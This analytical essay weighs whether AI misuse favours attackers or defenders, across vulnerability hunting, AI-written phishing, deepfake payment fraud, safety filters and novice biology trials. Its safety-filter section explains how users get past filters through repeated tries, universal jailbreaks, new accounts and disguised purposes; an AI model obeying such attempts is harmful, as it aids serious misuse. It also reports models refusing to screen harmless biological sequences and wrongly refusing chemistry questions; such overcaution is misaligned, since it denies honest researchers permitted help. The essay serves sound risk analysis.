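Defenders can improve faster than attackers because they own the code and some of them get strong models early, as Anthropic's partners did through Project Glasswing. Suppose AI multiplies Brian's testing by 1,000 but Paddy's by only 100. If Brian fixes 99 per cent of the bugs he finds, Paddy has about one usable bug, instead of the ten he would have if his testing had also grown 1,000-fold. If Brian fixes only half, Paddy has 50. Early access therefore helps most when defenders quickly fix what they find.

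How long a lead lasts depends on who controls the best models. Lohn thinks a few organisations might keep these models to themselves if the models are very expensive to run or depend on a secret method. Companies that sell access can refuse customers and keep records of what they do, but this becomes hard with very many users, and users may also switch to a less scrupulous provider. Once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can do much to restrict it. The PaperCut attackers used a DeepSeek model, which Anthropic and OpenAI could not withdraw.

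Many organisations would also waste a head start. If attackers got an equally good open model six months after defenders, a hospital that takes 471 days to put a fix in place would be exposed for more than nine months. Some organisations go without fixes for much longer. The PaperCut attacker, for example, could still use two flaws from 2021.

Attackers may not need the best model either. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, an article on the security company ESET's news site, describes work by Yan Shoshitaishvili and undergraduate students at Arizona State University. They compared their results with those of Claude Mythos, which had reportedly found 479 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Using older GPT models, the team found about 300 vulnerabilities, then about 600 after improving the models' search workflows, and about 1,000 after training the models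 on the properties of known vulnerabilities. The team's count and Mythos's may not use the same standard of proof, but it seems a small team can make up for much of an older model's weakness.

### Are scanned projects running out of flaws?

The Arizona team's first improvement to its search of the kernel turned up about 300 more flaws, and the second turned up about 400 more. If few flaws had been left, the second improvement should have turned up fewer than the first. The team was finding flaws faster than it could report them, because it researched each one in detail and proposed a fix.

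Microsoft's monthly security updates don't suggest that flaws are running out either. WeLiveSecurity counts 169 vulnerabilities in April 2026, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. Only 208 of the June total were in Microsoft's own products. These totals depend on how hard people are looking, so they can't show how many flaws remain.

The article nevertheless argues that the discovery of flaws may be approaching a peak. People could never have checked all the software written over the past thirty years, but AI might eventually do so. After that, researchers would find more old flaws only when the models improved, and developers could use the same models to check new programs before release. The author admits that this may be "misplaced optimism". Somebody would also have to fix the flaws, and much of that old software no longer has a maintainer.

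Comparing two independent searches gives a better estimate of how many flaws remain. If each finds 100 flaws and 80 are the same, there are probably about 125 in total (100 × 100 / 80). In Wang and colleagues' 2025 test, GPT-5 found 22 new flaws and GPT-4.1 found seven, with four in common, which gives a rough total of 39. Together the models found 25, so about 14 would have remained. The true number is probably higher, because two models are more likely to both find the easy flaws.

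curl may be further along than most projects. AI tools had already led to hundreds of fixes there, and the scans of May and November 2026 turned up only six vulnerabilities between them, all of low severity. That could mean that serious flaws are becoming scarce, though curl had also raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability. But Luna Tong also used Anthropic's scanner to find a flaw that curl rated high, its first since October 2023.

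## Does the argument hold for fraud, AI safety filters and biological attacks?

Attackers gain most from an unreliable AI when attempts take little time or money, nobody notices the failures and successes are easy to recognise. Defenders lose most when false alarms waste a lot of time or money. These conditions are not specific to software, so the argument should also apply to other kinds of misuse that meet them.

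### Phishing at three cents an email

Email fraud meets the argument's conditions well. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors each email to its recipient. They recruited 101 people around universities, who expected targeted marketing and didn't know the study was about phishing. An ordinary scam email got 12 per cent of recipients to click a link. Emails by human experts got 54 per cent, as did emails that an AI researched, wrote and sent by itself. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI's true rate could be from about 35 to 70 per cent.

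The AI profiled the wrong person for 4 per cent of its targets. An email based on such a profile will usually fail, which wastes about four cents. Checking an email took a person about a minute even when nothing needed correcting, which at $100 an hour costs $1.67, or some 40 times as much as the email. In a fourth group, where people checked and corrected the AI's work, 56 per cent clicked, which is practically the same as without checking, so this attacker would do best to leave the mistakes in.

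*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular security training. For the personalised emails, the system started from an email address, searched the web and wrote a message based on what it found. It ran open models on the researchers' own computers, so no AI company could have noticed a criminal doing the same.

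| Kind of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0 per cent in the first row because it divides by the 3,310 emails sent.)

The researcher's emails worked more than twice as well as the AI's, but 100 of them took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write. At $100 an hour, that came to about $49 a click. The AI's emails cost about $150 altogether, or 45 cents a click.

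Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, while a press release from their institute, BIFOLD, titled *AI Goes Phishing*, gives a factor of 2.4. Both figures are probably too high, because the personalised emails went only to people with public information about them online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. About 600 people with public information got generic emails, and roughly 6 per cent of them clicked, so personalisation less than doubled the rate among comparable people. On the other hand, BIFOLD points out that the staff had received training and a warning, and that the researchers used simple models. The university had also told its spam filter to let the emails through, which no real attacker can count on.

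Sending 29 emails costs less than a dollar and, at a click rate of 10 per cent, gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one click. The fraudster still has to turn that click into a theft, and in Herley's account of scams the expensive work starts when somebody answers. But the sender can see which emails get clicks. In a Reuters test that Carrier Management (2025) describes, about 11 per cent of 108 older Americans clicked on AI-written emails. Only five of the nine emails drew any clicks, so a fraudster could drop the other four.

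Defenders can use AI to filter emails too. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, judge 381 emails, and it flagged 97.25 per cent of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. Against that filter, an attacker whose emails fool one reader in ten would need to send about 364 emails per click instead of ten. That would raise the cost of a click from 30 cents to about $11, which is still cheap. Only 18 of the test emails were legitimate, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15 per cent, which few offices would accept.

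### Fifteen transfers

The Arup fraud of January 2024 worked differently. According to the South China Morning Post, an employee in the firm's Hong Kong finance department got a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that he had doubts at first but put them aside. He joined a video call with the officer and several other people, all of them fake. Police told reporters that the fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Over a week, the employee made 15 transfers totaling $25.6 million to five bank accounts.

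These fraudsters couldn't easily retry, because they had to prepare a fake of each person and a failed call would have warned the company. They also needed the payments to go through unquestioned. If each one had a 5 per cent chance of prompting a question, all 15 would go through only 46 per cent of the time (0.95^15), but they didn't need all 15. Unlike a spy, who gets nothing if caught one step before reaching the files, a fraudster caught at the tenth payment may already have the first nine.

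Banks and finance departments could stop more fraud by blocking more payments, but most of the payments they blocked would be honest. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent and would each cause a loss of $2,000. Its software stops 90 of them, saving $180,000. Each honest payment it blocks costs $20 in phone calls and lost business, so blocking 0.5 per cent of them, about 5,000 a day, costs $100,000. As with intrusion alerts, most of these blocks are false alarms because fraud is so rare: 98 per cent of the blocked payments are honest. If the software blocks more than 0.9 per cent of honest payments, the false alarms cost more than it saves.

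Large payments are easier to protect. Arup's averaged $1.7 million. If ringing the supposed sender on a known number costs $20, the call is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above about one in 85,000. A company can therefore afford to check every payment of that size, even though nearly all the checks will be unnecessary. For a $50 payment, the same call is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is above 40 per cent.

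### A filter that sees every failure

AI companies use safety filters, which check users' requests and the model's answers and block any that could help someone do serious harm. If a filter misses 1 per cent of harmful requests at random, a user with unlimited tries will need 100 on average to get through, at a few cents each.

But the company can record every blocked request, so failures are much more visible here than in email fraud. Suppose the company bans the account after 10 per cent of blocks. A user then gets through from about 9 per cent of accounts, by the earlier formula for success before detection, and needs 11 accounts on average for one success. If half of all blocks lead to a ban, the user needs about 50 accounts.

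Companies do ban users, and the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of hackers were only some of those it banned in a year. A ban hinders users less if they can easily come back. According to McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, users in five biology cases that Anthropic made public in September 2026 had got round its regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Someone who runs an open model at home has no account that a company could ban.

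The filter's mistakes may also be related. A user with ten forbidden questions would need about 1,000 tries if each question had to get through separately, but far fewer if one trick, called a universal jailbreak, worked for all of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares several filters by the number of serious weaknesses testers found per thousand queries. This rate is more informative than the share of requests blocked because it shows how much work an attacker has to do.

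Users' reports suggest that safeguards in 2025 missed a great deal. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' (2026) *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could also be used for harm. Nobody counted the requests, so this figure is not a miss rate. The models are also now old.

The rate of false refusals depends heavily on who is asking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier Anthropic filter wrongly blocked 1.5 per cent of ordinary chemistry exam questions but 26 per cent of much harder ones. At the higher rate, a chemist who asks four hard questions has a 70 per cent chance of being refused at least once. A larger version of the filter made fewer of these mistakes without letting more attacks through, so here greater reliability does help the defender.

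Some false refusals affect people who are trying to prevent harm. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which AI models were asked to screen biological sequences for dangerous ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins and 37 of 100 harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused none.

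Users who get past a safety filter know it at once, because the model answers, but they don't yet know whether the answer is right. Testing a laboratory procedure may take weeks.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest study of AI help with laboratory work, a trial by the research group Active Site. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. They worked without guidance, could repeat a task as often as they liked, and could all use the internet. A random half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off.

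Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and it can't rule out a moderate benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

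A beginner will struggle with a process in which several steps must all succeed. Someone with an independent 40 per cent chance on each of the three core tasks would complete all three 6 per cent of the time. Retries could raise that figure, as they do for an intruder in a computer network, but retries in a laboratory are slow and expensive. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, and only nine of the 153 participants completed all three tasks. The participants also had a safe, fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would have to set one up without attracting attention, and an accident could infect the attacker first.

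Wrong answers from the AI seem to have hurt the participants' results. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked at one task whose first step, choosing materials and a method, needed only a computer. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had requested several materials, only some of which were right. By their last attempt, 31 of the 60 were using a combination or a method that could not have worked. Of the other 29, 12 (41 per cent) completed the task.

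If all 60 participants had started with a sound plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the models often gave wrong advice, and the participants often followed it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer.

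In biology, unlike in hacking, an AI's mistakes hold back the person who would misuse it. The thief at the dental clinic could discard two wrong answers within a minute, but these novices acted on theirs in the laboratory. This protection weakens as the models improve, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they had seen.

Nobody has published a trial of comparable size with the newer models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small test in which novices wrote plans with Reflection's new model or a rival model. The result wasn't statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, though Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

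AI helped novices a great deal on computer-based tasks in 2025. Zhang and colleagues gave biology problems to 57 people, some of whom worked for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests experts had also taken. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, which suggests the novices couldn't always tell good answers from bad.

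People with some training may therefore gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, argues that users with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the users in Anthropic's five biology cases were researchers, though their work could also have had peaceful uses.

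### When one success is a catastrophe

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because some misuse would need only basic skills. The warning matters because, while one successful email fraud may gain the attacker a few thousand dollars, one successful biological attack might kill a very large number of people.

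The attacker's need for only one success therefore matters most here, if we count all attackers together. Suppose 500 people try, each with a one in a thousand chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 39 per cent. If AI made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be far lower, but they show why a modest benefit to each attacker could still matter.

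The size of the harm also affects how many false alarms are worth accepting. If answering a question had one chance in ten million of leading to an attack that cost $1 billion, refusing to answer would save $100 on average. That may well be more than the refusal costs an honest biologist. A filter for dangerous biology can therefore reasonably raise far more false alarms than a bank's fraud filter, except where its refusals hamper defensive work such as screening.

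Compared with opportunistic cyberattacks, the other three differ most in how soon the attacker can tell that a try has worked:

| Kind of misuse | What a try costs | Who notices a failure | How the attacker recognises success | What a false alarm costs the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic cyberattack | Cents to a few dollars | Often nobody, and other targets remain | The system opens, usually within seconds | Analysts' time, or an outage |
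| Email fraud | About three cents an email | Sometimes a spam filter or a wary reader | Somebody clicks, then pays | A lost email or a blocked payment |
| Getting past a safety filter | Cents, plus the risk of a ban | The AI company, unless the model runs on the user's own computer | The model answers at once, but the answer may be wrong | An honest user goes without help |
| Biological attack | Weeks of work, a lot of money and a risk of infection | Possibly suppliers or the authorities, while the attacker may miss it for weeks | Only by slow laboratory tests | Delays to honest research, including work on defences |
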